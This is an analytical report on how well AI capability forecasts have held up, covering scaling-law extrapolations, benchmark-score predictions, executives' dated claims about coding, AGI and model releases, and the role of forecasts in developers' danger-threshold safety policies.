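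This extrapolation is much shorter than GPT-4's, but the evidence is better because Marin has published the models and the data behind its charts. Other researchers have used them to check the team's forecast. *Meta Models* (2026) took 81 small Delphi runs and compared several ways of predicting the loss of seven larger ones. The Delphi team's earlier forecast was off by 0.018 on average. A standard scaling law fitted to the 81 runs was off by 0.149, about eight times as much, so the team's success depended on its fitting method as well as its data. A machine-learning method was off by only 0.009, but its designers were working on runs that had already finished.

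Marin then tried again with a model of a different design that used about as much computing power. In *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, Percy Liang (2026), a computer scientist on the project, reports that the team registered a predicted loss of 2.252 before launch, and presents this as a way of knowing that a model will be good before training starts. The actual loss was lower than predicted. This is a good engineering result, but it is also a forecasting error in the direction that matters for safety, because the model was better than its developers had predicted.

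### From loss to test scores

A loss of 1.40 doesn't tell anyone whether a model can pass an exam. To forecast a score, laboratories usually add a second step.

Meta predicted the benchmark accuracy of its flagship Llama 3 model in two steps. It first related computing power to the loss on the correct answers to a benchmark's questions, using only small models trained with up to 10²² FLOPs. It then related that loss to accuracy with an S-shaped curve. To reduce how far this curve had to be extrapolated, Meta also included its older Llama 2 models, some of which had used much more computing power. This assumed that the Llama 2 models would lie on the same curve, even though they were trained on different data and divided text into tokens differently.

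The flagship used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, or 3,800 times as many as the largest of the small models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* rounds this up to four orders of magnitude. It shows the result for one benchmark, the ARC Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren. It reports that the forecast "only slightly underestimates" the final score. The text gives neither the error in percentage points nor the method's results on other benchmarks.

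The Allen Institute for AI reported its errors more fully. It used the same two steps with a "model ladder", a series of small models that differed in number of parameters and amount of training text. It used the ladder to forecast scores on eight tasks for two larger models, with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. The forecasts were within 2 percentage points of the actual scores for both models on four tasks, and the average error on the other four was 6.9 points. Scores on those other four also varied a good deal between neighbouring saved versions of a model, so some of the error comes from noise in the scores themselves. A shorter ladder, which would have cost less to train, gave worse forecasts.

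The S-shaped curve can turn a small error in loss into a large error in score. Suppose that the losses in the invented example are losses on the correct answers to a four-choice test, and that

accuracy = 25% + 75%/(1 + e^(10(L − 1.4))).

On this curve, a model with a very high loss scores 25%, the same as guessing, and one with a very low loss scores close to 100%. The three loss forecasts of 1.34, 1.40 and 1.47 convert to scores of about 73%, 62.5% and 50%. All three formulas fitted the small runs almost perfectly, yet their predicted scores span 23 points. If the test were so easy or so hard that the model fell on a flat part of the curve, the same loss forecasts would give nearly equal scores.

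Some researchers therefore skip the middle step and predict accuracy directly from computing power. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) proposes a formula for this and reports that it extrapolates better than the two-step method, in which the errors of the two fits compound. But fitting a direct formula requires small models that score above chance, and many of them don't on hard tests.

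### Why scores are less predictable than loss

The two-step method also ignores the probabilities a model gives to the wrong answers. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) argues that this is a main reason why scores on multiple-choice tests are hard to predict. A model gets such a question right if it gives the correct option a higher probability than each of the others, but a scaling law for the correct option doesn't predict the probabilities of the others. The figures below are invented.

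| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct option | 2% | 6% |
| Probability of the most tempting wrong option | 1% | 7% |
| Probability of each of the other two | 1% | 1% |
| Loss on the correct option | 3.91 | 2.81 |
| Correct option's share of the four | 40% | 40% |
| Answer | Right | Wrong |

The large model has learned what a plausible answer looks like, so it gives the correct option a higher probability, but the probability of a plausible wrong option has risen even more. As a result, it now gets the question wrong even though its loss has improved by more than a full point.

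Schaeffer and colleagues used five model families and twelve benchmarks to measure, for each question, the correlation between models' results and the computing power used to train them. On the ARC Challenge, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the result was the log probability of the correct answer. The figure fell to 40% when the result was the correct answer's share of the probability given to the available options, and it fell further when each question was scored as right or wrong. The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern. The Brier score, a smoother measure that some earlier work had suggested using instead of accuracy, did not restore the lost correlation because it also depends on the wrong options.

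These correlations are for single questions, but a developer forecasts the average over a whole test. Averaging hundreds of questions cancels out much of the irregularity, which is how Meta could forecast results on the same benchmark accurately. Schaeffer and colleagues mention earlier work by Gadre and others, who found clearer trends after averaging dozens of benchmarks than on individual ones.

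### How many tasks follow a trend

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined the 46 tasks on which Gadre's team had tested its models. Performance improved smoothly as loss fell on 18 of them, or 39%. On some of the others, models got worse with scale, or got worse and then better. Some tasks showed no trend or too much noise to see one, and on some, performance stayed flat before improving suddenly.

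The 39% figure also depends on details of the experiment. Lourie and colleagues found ten tasks that a second team had also used, and on three of them the trend looked different. CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, gave a clean trend in the second team's experiments and an irregular one in Gadre's, where the questions had fewer answer choices. The yes-or-no test BoolQ showed no trend in the second team's results because that team's models covered too narrow a range of losses. On one task, measuring the loss on computer code instead of web pages reversed which of two sets of training data seemed better.

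Lourie and colleagues classified the shapes of curves and did not make forecasts, so their 39% figure doesn't mean that a developer would be badly wrong about the other 61% of tasks. The 39% also includes only tasks whose curves closely fit one simple formula, and a task that improves suddenly may follow an S-shaped curve that is regular but hard to predict. They acknowledge that the methods they tested, which were those in use at the time, could improve. Still, the finding is a good reason to distrust a laboratory that shows one successful benchmark, as Meta did, without saying how many it tried.

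Researchers disagree about how far loss determines ability. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review, cites evidence that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same abilities, even if their size and design differ. But *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs* (2025) reports that, at equal loss, models trained with a gradually declining learning rate did worse on tests than models trained with a constant one. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) also describes models with nearly identical loss and substantially different scores. It is therefore safest to assume that a forecast holds only for the training recipe on which the laboratory fitted it. Laboratories change their recipes between generations, often because the new one gets better scores.

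Two newer methods try to handle irregular tasks. *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs* groups a benchmark's questions by difficulty, fits a curve to each group and forecasts only the groups whose curves can be extended, much as OpenAI did with HumanEval. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces formulas with a neural network trained on the histories of publicly available models. The network's average error over 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for S-shaped scaling laws. It needs a model's scores from earlier in training, so a developer can use it to predict how a run will continue, but not to decide whether to start one.

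### When every small model scores zero

The problems that OpenAI left out of its HumanEval forecast are still the hardest to forecast. If every small model scores zero on a problem, there is no trend to extend. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) get around this by giving the small models help, such as a worked solution with half of the words blanked out. They then fit a formula that predicts a model's score from the computing power used to train it and the amount of help it receives. To forecast the large model's score without help, they enter its computing power and set the help to zero.

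They tested this on Marin's Delphi models and GSM8K, a set of math word problems for schoolchildren. When the models saw none of the solution, they scored about zero until training reached 10²² FLOPs. When they saw half of each solution, every model trained with at least 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs scored above 7%, so researchers can measure a trend with about a thousandth of the compute. Showing more of the solution affected scores much as more compute did. Larger models generally scored higher than smaller ones however much of the solution they saw, which makes it reasonable to extend the pattern to a model that sees none of it.

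The largest Delphi model scored 25.9%. The new method forecast that score to within 3 percentage points, using only models with up to a thousandth of the largest model's computing power. For this forecast, the team used a different kind of help, in which a stronger model that could see the solution influenced the choice of each token. An ordinary scaling law fitted to the same small models was 13 points too low, and adding models with up to a tenth of the largest model's computing power only reduced the error to 12 points. Across all the model families and benchmarks tested, the new method reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

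The comparison slightly favors the method, because van Adrichem and colleagues designed it for cases where ordinary scaling laws perform worst, and they already had the results they were forecasting. Registering a forecast before a large run, as Marin did for loss, would be a decisive test. Even so, 13 points is a large error for the ordinary method. A developer who relied on it would have expected the large model to solve about one problem in eight, but it solved one in four.

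### What later training and elicitation do to a forecast

Everything so far concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Before release, laboratories also fine-tune the model on examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned high scores. In 2023 this later training made little difference to many test scores. OpenAI found that GPT-4 did equally well on the multiple-choice parts of exams before and after it. A forecast of the pretrained model's scores on those questions would therefore have held for the released model too.

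Later training makes forecasting harder when it helps small and large models by different amounts. Meta tried ending pretraining with a small amount of high-quality data, including GSM8K's training questions. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, this improved the 8-billion-parameter model's GSM8K performance by 24.0% but had a negligible effect on the 405-billion-parameter model. Adding the smaller model's gain to the larger model's expected score would have made the forecast too high.

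Reinforcement learning has its own scaling trends. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) describes a run that took 100,000 hours of processor time, and a curve fitted to its early stages closely matched its final performance. Such a fit can help a developer decide whether to continue a run. But the paper also found that different training methods level off at different levels of performance, so a curve fitted to one method can't be used to forecast another. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) tested forecasts for runs with ten times the computing power of the fitted ones. It then used the forecasts to set up a run with a hundred times the computing power, a scale at which a full test would have been too expensive. The evidence for reinforcement learning therefore supports much shorter extrapolations than the evidence for loss, where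 Marin's forecast covered a 300-fold increase in computing power and GPT-4's covered a 10,000-fold increase.

Pretraining results can still predict how models score after reinforcement learning. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) gave models of different sizes the same amount of reinforcement learning and found that pretraining loss strongly predicted their scores afterwards, better than it predicted their scores after fine-tuning alone. The finding applies to a fixed amount of reinforcement learning. Scores level off only after a very long run, and only the smallest models, with 20 million parameters, trained long enough to show where. No one has checked whether such a forecast holds when a laboratory decides halfway through to do ten times as much reinforcement learning as planned.

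Elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability in a test, can change a score without any further training. Suppose a model solves a certain programming task on 20% of attempts. If it gets ten attempts and an automatic check identifies any success, its chance of solving the task is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%, provided the attempts are independent. Forecasts of 20% and 89% could both be right about the same model. The developer has to state in advance how many attempts, which tools and what instructions the model will get, none of which can be inferred from pretraining loss.

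The effect is probably greatest for agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out long tasks. No laboratory seems to have published a forecast of an agent's score from small training runs, and small models fail at most such tasks, which leaves little to extrapolate. Outside researchers have instead extended the trend in the scores of models already released. One such forecast predicted that at the beginning of 2026, agents with simple, general-purpose tools would score 54% on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which agents fix bugs in real software, and that the best agents built by then would score 87%. The researchers warned that both figures might be too low because they had not accounted for recent gains from letting models think for longer.

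The 33-point gap between those two figures comes from assumptions about elicitation, and it exceeds even the 21-point median error that van Adrichem and colleagues found in their tests of ordinary scaling laws. A developer's forecast of loss deserves a good deal of trust if the training recipe stays the same, but a forecast of a benchmark score deserves less and should include an error margin of several points even when the small models already do well. A scaling law fitted to pretraining gives at most a rough starting point for predicting the performance of an agent that will go through months of further training and then work with tools that don't exist yet.

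## Language models: dates and abilities announced in advance

Scaling laws predict little about a finished product, so most public forecasts of what the next model will do come from executives and staff, in interviews, talks and posts on X. These forecasters seldom explain their method but often give a date, and as of December 2026 many of those dates have passed. Journalists often overstate the forecasts, so the original wording matters.

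### Whose code Amodei meant

On 10 March 2025, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the developer of Claude, said that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in "three to six months", or between 10 June and 10 September 2025. He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI wrote essentially all code. Both remarks are in the Council on Foreign Relations transcript *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). No outcome could refute the second forecast, because he said only that it "may" happen.

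Amodei did not say whose code he meant. Fortune (2025) reported that week that he meant all code produced. If so, he was wrong by a wide margin. In January 2026, more than four months after the window closed, Fortune (2026) put AI's share of code at about 20 to 40% in most businesses other than Anthropic. The magazine wrongly gave the window as six to nine months, which made the forecast look slightly better than it was.

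If Amodei meant Anthropic's own code, his forecast was closer to being right. In an interview in autumn 2025, he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether the model was writing 90% of all Anthropic's code, Amodei answered, "on many teams". Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* reproduces the exchange and disputes the claim. Redwood, an AI safety group that had talked to Anthropic employees, estimated that AI wrote about 50% of the lines the company merged into a shared code base. It thought the share might be closer to 90% if the count included scripts that were run once and thrown away.

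Both figures could be right. Suppose that in one week staff merge 50 lines they wrote and 50 lines AI wrote, and AI also writes 400 lines of throwaway scripts. AI then wrote 50% of the merged code and 90% of all the code (450 of 500 lines).

Redwood guessed that "three to six months" implied a 65% chance within six months, though Amodei never gave that probability. At 65%, a miss would carry a Brier penalty of 0.42. Redwood expected AI to be writing 90% of Anthropic's code, on a reasonable definition, nine to fifteen months after the forecast, or between December 2025 and June 2026. That would be a few months later than Amodei predicted for his own company. By January 2026 Anthropic was saying that Claude had written nearly all of its Claude Cowork tool, though one new product is weak evidence about a whole company's code.

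Redwood was less troubled by the error than by Amodei's failure to admit it. Amodei and Redwood disagreed about what was already happening inside his company, which he was well placed to find out. Redwood advised putting little trust in his off-the-cuff figures and more in precise statements in Anthropic's system cards, the technical documents released with each model, because more people check those.

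Mark Zuckerberg made a similar forecast about Meta in 2025, but he was more careful to specify whose code he meant and what didn't count. *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly collection, quotes his guess that in 12 to 18 months AI would write most of the code for the company's own coding-agent projects, and "I don't mean autocomplete." Only Meta has the figures needed to check the forecast.

### OpenAI's research intern

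In late October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted that the company had set "internal goals" of an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and "a true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. He added, "We may totally fail at this goal." *Bluesky Thread* (timkellogg.me, 2025) reproduces the post. *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'* (Cawley, 2026) reports that he had called both dates plausible on a livestream the day before the post. A reporter for The Information described the dates as a "very specific prediction" by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, but they were goals. Calling them plausible gives some indication of how likely Altman thought they were, but the word could mean 30% or 70%.

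On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met the first goal, "according to our measurements". It defined an intern as a system that people can direct to do clearly specified pieces of research, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Altman's post had not defined the term, so OpenAI set the goal, defined it and judged the result. Fortune (2026) rightly described the result as a success by the company's own metrics. Three weeks later, Altman dropped the qualification and told developers, "We now have an AI research intern" (Constantin (2026), in *‘We now have an AI research intern’*).

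There is good evidence that staff use the agents heavily. By mid-August the research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, and the median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at OpenAI's customer prices. But as eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, the 3.1 figure measures how much work staff hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. It also includes time agents spend on failed experiments.

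Evidence about success matters more for the goal, but it is thinner. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had finished the tasks researchers gave them, and found that success rates generally rose between January and July. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. This fits the definition, since an intern works under direction. But the definition also mentions tasks of a few days, and the announcement gives no success rate for those. It also doesn't mention the "hundreds of thousands of GPUs" (specialised processors) on which Altman had said the intern would run. The fairest assessment is that OpenAI met its goal by its own definition, but outsiders can't check the hardest part.

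The same figures help assess a 2025 forecast by Julian Schrittwieser, who worked on AlphaGo Zero and later joined Anthropic. He wrote that by mid-2026 models would be able to "autonomously work for full days (8 working hours)". He was probably right if he meant that models could sometimes do this, but OpenAI's rate of interventions suggests he was too optimistic if he meant that people could rely on it.

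### Release dates for GPT-5 and Grok 5

Altman's 2025 forecasts of when OpenAI would release its models covered only weeks or months and were mostly accurate. On 12 February he posted that GPT-4.5 would arrive in weeks and GPT-5 in months. GPT-4.5 came out 15 days later and GPT-5 on 7 August, just under six months later. His only clear miss was writing that OpenAI would no longer release its reasoning model o3 on its own. He corrected this on 4 April, saying that o3 would come out after all, probably in a couple of weeks, and GPT-5 in a few months. The waits were 12 days and four months.

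He was much vaguer about GPT-5's abilities. On a podcast in July 2025, he said the model had answered a question that baffled him, and that this made him feel useless. Listeners could reasonably expect something remarkable, but he hadn't made a specific prediction that could be tested once GPT-5 was released.

Elon Musk has had more trouble predicting the release of Grok 5, the next major model from his company xAI. Research & Development World reported that xAI originally planned to launch it by the end of 2025. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026*, Musk told investors on 14 November 2025 that it would be "the smartest AI in the world by a significant margin", and the plan was then to release it in the first quarter of 2026. In August 2026 he said it should arrive before the end of the year, according to CometAPI, a company that sells access to models. On 10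 November he thought it might need another two or three months. It was still unreleased on 7 December, according to 凤凰网's Chinese-language article *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026).

| Date of statement | Expected release of Grok 5 | Longest wait implied |
|---|---|---|
| 14 November 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | 4½ months |
| 4 August 2026 | Before the end of 2026 | 5 months |
| 10 November 2026 | Perhaps two or three more months | 3 months |

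After almost nine months of work, the expected wait for Grok 5 was no shorter than at the start. One cause was that xAI rewrote its training software from scratch, which Musk said took six to eight months. EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026) reports that he gave the rewrite as one reason for the delay to an earlier model, Grok 4.8. The plan for Grok 5 may also have changed. In November 2025 Musk described a model with 6 trillion parameters, but by April 2026 xAI was also training one with 10 trillion, and he did not say which would be called Grok 5.

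The delay also makes Musk's forecast about Grok 5's ability harder to fulfil, because rivals keep releasing better models. He seems aware of this, since in September 2026 he said only that Grok 5 might surpass everything then available, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克放话：Grok 4.9或能与Astra/Fable同级、Grok 5有望实现AGI* (2026). In November he admitted that Grok 4.8 would not beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which he called a masterpiece, though he thought Grok 5 should.

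Musk also proposed a test similar to the Dota 2 matches, using League of Legends, another video game between two teams of five. On 25 November 2025 he posted, "Let’s see if @Grok5 can beat the best human team @LeagueOfLegends in 2026" (VnExpress' *Elon Musk challenges top League of Legends team to face AI Grok*). The wording makes this a challenge rather than a forecast. Grok would watch the monitor through a camera, and its reactions and clicking would be limited to human speed. These terms rule out the advantages that made AlphaStar's early wins hard to interpret. Sheep Esports (2025) reported that T1, the reigning world champions, accepted and that a co-founder of the game's publisher offered to discuss it. No match seems to have taken place, and with Grok 5 still unreleased in December, little time is left for one in 2026.

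### Musk's dates for AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition. In an April 2024 interview, Musk defined it as AI "smarter than the smartest human" and expected it "probably next year, within two years", according to KSL's *Tesla's Musk predicts AI will be smarter than the smartest human*. *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year* (Morris, 2024) quotes the same conversation slightly differently. Musk has renewed the forecast several times.

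| Made | Musk's words | Latest date | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | "probably around the end of next year" | End of 2025 | Missed |
| April 2024 | "within two years" | April 2026 | Missed |
| 2025 | "It may happen this year", otherwise "next year for sure" | End of 2026 | Open for a few more weeks |
| January 2026 | "no later than next year" | End of 2027 | Open |

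*2025 in AI predictions* graded a similar forecast for 2025 "mostly false". Its only reservation was that models were already far better than people at some things and much worse at others. Musk's later remarks support the grade. At Davos in January 2026, he said that AI smarter than any human "might" arrive by the end of the year (the World Economic Forum published a transcript), so he evidently didn't think it had arrived in 2025. In September, when asked how close Grok 4.8 was to AGI, he replied that Grok 5 would be AGI.

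His outer limit was two years away in April 2024 and still nearly two years away in January 2026, so it had moved back about as fast as time had passed. A forecast like this will eventually be right if AGI ever arrives, but a listener can learn almost nothing from its date.

In November 2025 Musk also gave Grok 5 about a 10% chance of achieving AGI, one of the few numerical probabilities any executive has given for a particular model. If he was using his 2024 definition and Grok 5 falls short, his forecast's Brier score will be only 0.01. His remark the following September sounds much more confident than 10%, so a scorer would have to choose between them.

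### Forecasts that were too cautious

Developers have also underestimated their systems, most clearly in mathematics, although people remember cautious forecasts less well than forecasts of imminent superintelligence. In July 2025 experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the main contest for secondary-school students, enough for a gold medal. No laboratory seems to have published a probability of this beforehand. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who had helped build Libratus, wrote afterwards that the result surprised even many researchers there. His remark isn't a forecast, because he was describing his colleagues' expectations after the event, but it is some evidence that they underestimated the model, since a company has little to gain from saying that its own staff didn't expect a success.

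Alexander Wei, who led OpenAI's effort, recalled that in 2021 his doctoral supervisor had asked him to predict AI's progress in mathematics by July 2025. Wei expected a score of 30% on MATH, a benchmark of school competition problems much easier than the Olympiad's, and thought other forecasters were too optimistic. Google's Minerva model scored 50% within a year. Wei was a student at the time, so this was an outsider's forecast, but it shows that someone who later built such a system had badly underestimated the pace of progress.

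OpenAI was cautious again in November 2025, when it said it expected AI in 2026 to be capable of "very small discoveries" and was "pretty confident" that systems in 2028 and beyond would make "more significant" ones. In November 2026, an AI-assisted proof appeared of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed and perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. OpenAI's statement was not strictly wrong, because a system that can make a great discovery can presumably make small ones, and the company never ruled out significant discoveries before 2028. But nobody who expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2026 would have forecast "very small discoveries" for that year. OpenAI had added that it could be wrong, but the date it set for more significant discoveries, based on what its "research progress appears to indicate", was more than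 a year too late.

Other forecasters were too early on the same question. In 2024, Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. The seven Millennium Prize problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis, each carry a $1 million prize. The forecast failed, for a penalty of 0.36. It counts as a developer forecast only if McLau was already working at OpenAI. Still, he was less than a year early about when AI would help to solve one of the problems.

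Errors in both directions are to be expected if developers have little idea when a particular hard problem will be solved. A problem nobody has solved gives no partial scores to extrapolate from, much like the programming problems that OpenAI left out of its GPT-4 forecast.

### o3 on FrontierMath

When a developer announces a benchmark score before releasing a model, customers will read that measurement as a forecast of the released model's performance. On 20 December 2024, OpenAI presented results for o3 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI had commissioned from mathematicians. Mark Chen, who led OpenAI's research, said that existing models scored below 2%, while o3 scored over 25% with "aggressive" use of computing power during the test. OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025. Epoch AI tested the released model within days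 and found a score of about 10%.

The two tests differed in three ways.

| | OpenAI, December 2024 | Epoch AI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Pre-release version | Released version |
| Computing power during the test | Very high | Ordinary |
| Problems | 180 | 290 |
| Score | About 25% | About 10% |

The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested o3 on a different benchmark in December, said the released model was different from the one it had tested and that every released version used less computing power. An OpenAI researcher said the company had adjusted the model for speed and everyday use. OpenAI's December chart had also included a lower score, close to the one Epoch AI found, but headlines focused on the 25% score.

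The larger set of problems can't explain the whole gap. A score of 25% on 180 problems means about 45 correct answers. If all 180 were still in the later set and the same model, tested in the same way, got all 110 additional problems wrong, it would still have scored 45 out of 290, or 15.5%. At least the remaining 5 or 6 points must come from the model version, the computing power or chance.

Chance probably explains little of the 15-point gap between the December and April scores. For a model that solves a share p of n problems, the standard error of the score is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 3.2 points for the December score and 1.8 for the April one. The standard error of the difference is √(3.2² + 1.8²), or 3.7 points, so the gap is about four standard errors. This calculation assumes that the two problem sets were equally hard.

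Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the remaining gap came from the model version and how much from the computing power, because customers never got the December version. OpenAI's reported measurement seems to have been accurate. But a buyer who expected 25% from the product would have been wrong by a factor of 2.5, and OpenAI's only warning was that it described its use of computing power as "aggressive".

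### Forecasts that are still open

Some of the most important dates have not arrived. *2025 in AI predictions* quotes most of the forecasts in this table.

| Source | Forecast or goal | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft AI, 2025 | Models that can act over unlimited periods, which "we basically have" by then | End of 2026 |
| Anthropic, 2025 | "Powerful AI", matching Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines | "Late 2026 or early 2027" |
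| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | Models as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners in many fields, able to do any remote work; 70–80% confident | March 2027 to March 2029 |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Goal: a true automated AI researcher | March 2028 |
| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind, 2025 | AGI; 50% chance | 2028 |
| Sholto Douglas, Anthropic, 2025 | Models capable of automating any white-collar job; "near guaranteed" | 2027–2028 |
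| Sam Altman, 2025 | AGI, "probably" | January 2029 |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind, 2025 | AI that can invent a conjecture like the Riemann hypothesis, not just prove one | 2028–2030 |

Anthropic's forecast will be among the easier ones to judge because the company listed the abilities it meant by powerful AI. Besides intellectual ability, the system must be able to use every interface available to a person doing digital work, reason on its own through tasks lasting up to weeks, and interact with the physical world. Amodei, the company's chief executive, made a forecast the same year that covers similar abilities but allows up to two more years, so his could still come true after the company's had failed. Redwood Research worried in 2025 that if the company's date began to look wrong, Anthropic would admit it late instead of revising the forecast during 2026.

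Hassabis chose inventing a conjecture as his test for AGI because it is a different ability from proving one, so the proof of the Riemann hypothesis does not settle his forecast.

### Benchmark scores, release dates and effects on work

The reliability of a forecast depends largely on how much of the outcome the developer controls. A company that announces a benchmark score chooses the model, the computing power and often the problems. The score is usually accurate under those conditions, and errors arise when someone applies it to different ones. Outsiders can correct for this if they know the conditions. They can also test the model themselves after release, which takes days.

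A company also controls its release dates, at least once the model works. Altman's dates held when he gave them a few weeks or months ahead for models that were well advanced. Musk gave a date for Grok 5 before xAI had decided to rebuild its training software, and confidence in the model itself would not have helped him foresee that delay. A company can also meet a date by releasing a weaker model or giving the name to a different one, so a punctual release is weak evidence that the developers foresaw the system's abilities.

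Effects on work are the hardest to forecast because they depend on thousands of other organisations. Amodei could see programmers at Anthropic adopting Claude quickly, and his forecast that AI would write 90% of code was only months early for them, but at most other businesses AI still wrote less than half that share in early 2026. Even a correct figure can mislead about productivity. Redwood guessed that engineers with 90% of their code written by AI would be less than twice as productive, because AI also makes it easy to write a lot of code that has little value.

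*2025 in AI predictions* found that most of the forecasts it could grade had overestimated progress, but it warned that people who expect dramatic change are more likely to make memorable short-term forecasts. The errors in mathematics show why the direction of error matters for safety. Overly optimistic forecasts disappoint customers and investors, but a developer that forecasts too cautiously can end up unprepared for what its system can do.

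## Forecasts that a model will reach a danger threshold

Some AI developers have published safety policies that set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability they consider dangerous, such as being able to help a person with ordinary scientific training make a biological weapon. The developers plan stronger safeguards for models that reach a threshold. These policies depend on forecasts, because a developer that starts building safeguards only when a model crosses a threshold will finish months too late.

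### Thresholds, tests and buffers

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July and has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems with enough access and skill to sabotage the organisations that rely on them, and one concerns AI that automates research, including AI research.

Safeguards can take months to build. In February 2026 Anthropic decided to develop an internal method for finding jailbreaks, the prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. The method had to work at least as well as the hundreds of people in the company's bug bounty programme combined, whom it pays to find jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) gives the target date as 1 January 2027 and the company's confidence as "moderate". Staff finished on 6 October 2026, nearly three months early, after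 seven and a half months of work.

Developers also test for dangerous abilities only at intervals, so a model can become dangerous between tests. To allow for this, Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, required staff to set their tests to give a warning while a model was still a factor of six below the danger level in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. The policy also required a new round of tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute. A model that only just avoided the warning could therefore increase its effective compute fourfold before the next round and still be a factor of 1.5 below the danger level.

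How much time this leaves depends on the speed of progress. The 2026 policy uses ninefold growth a year as an example of normal progress. At that rate, growing by a factor F takes 12 × log F / log 9 months. The last column shows the same steps at twice that speed, or 81-fold growth a year.

| | Ninefold growth a year | 81-fold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| Fourfold growth, until the next tests | 7.6 months | 3.8 months |
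| Sixfold growth, until the danger level | 9.8 months | 4.9 months |
| Time left after the next tests | 2.2 months | 1.1 months |

Even at the normal rate, 2.2 months is much less than the time Anthropic needed for its jailbreak project. The buffer should catch a model before it becomes dangerous, but the safeguards will be ready in time only if somebody has predicted the need for them. The buffer also depends on a forecast that six times the effective compute won't take a model from the test level to beyond the danger level. An ability that appears suddenly, like solving the programming problems that OpenAI left out of its GPT-4 forecast, could make that forecast wrong.

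Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure in October 2024, saying that the science of evaluations was "not currently mature enough to make confident predictions about the precise buffer". Staff instead had to argue that a model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, in the words of an earlier edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, and to estimate informally what further training would add. This was more honest about what the company knew, but outsiders couldn't check these judgements as they could the earlier figure.

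### Warnings before stronger safeguards

After testing Claude 3.7 Sonnet's knowledge of biological and other weapons, Anthropic wrote in the model's February 2025 system card that there was a "substantial probability" that its next model would need AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections against misuse and theft. Anthropic had published outline plans for these protections in October 2024. On 22 May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4, the first model with ASL-3 protections. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released the same day, stayed at the lower level.

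The forecast was useful because it came three months ahead and named the next model. It is hard to score, though, because "substantial probability" could mean 30%, which gives a Brier penalty of 0.49, or 70%, which gives 0.09. Anthropic also hadn't established that Opus 4 had the dangerous ability. It called the step precautionary and said it could not clearly rule the ability out, though it had done so for every earlier model.

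Anthropic also made the protections slightly easier to complete. On 14 May, eight days before the release, it changed the ASL-3 security standard to no longer cover theft by sophisticated insiders. It argued that the main danger at this level was large numbers of users getting past a model's restrictions, and that the few employees able to steal a model added little risk. That may be right, but the late change makes it harder to tell whether Anthropic correctly forecast how long its original safeguards would take.

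OpenAI's policy has a similar threshold called "High". A model reaches it in biology if the model can meaningfully help novices who are trying to create known biological threats. In February 2025 the company wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of this ability, and in June it said it expected upcoming models to reach High. On 17 July it released ChatGPT agent, the first model it treated as High in biology. As Anthropic had with Opus 4, OpenAI called this treatment a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the model met the definition.

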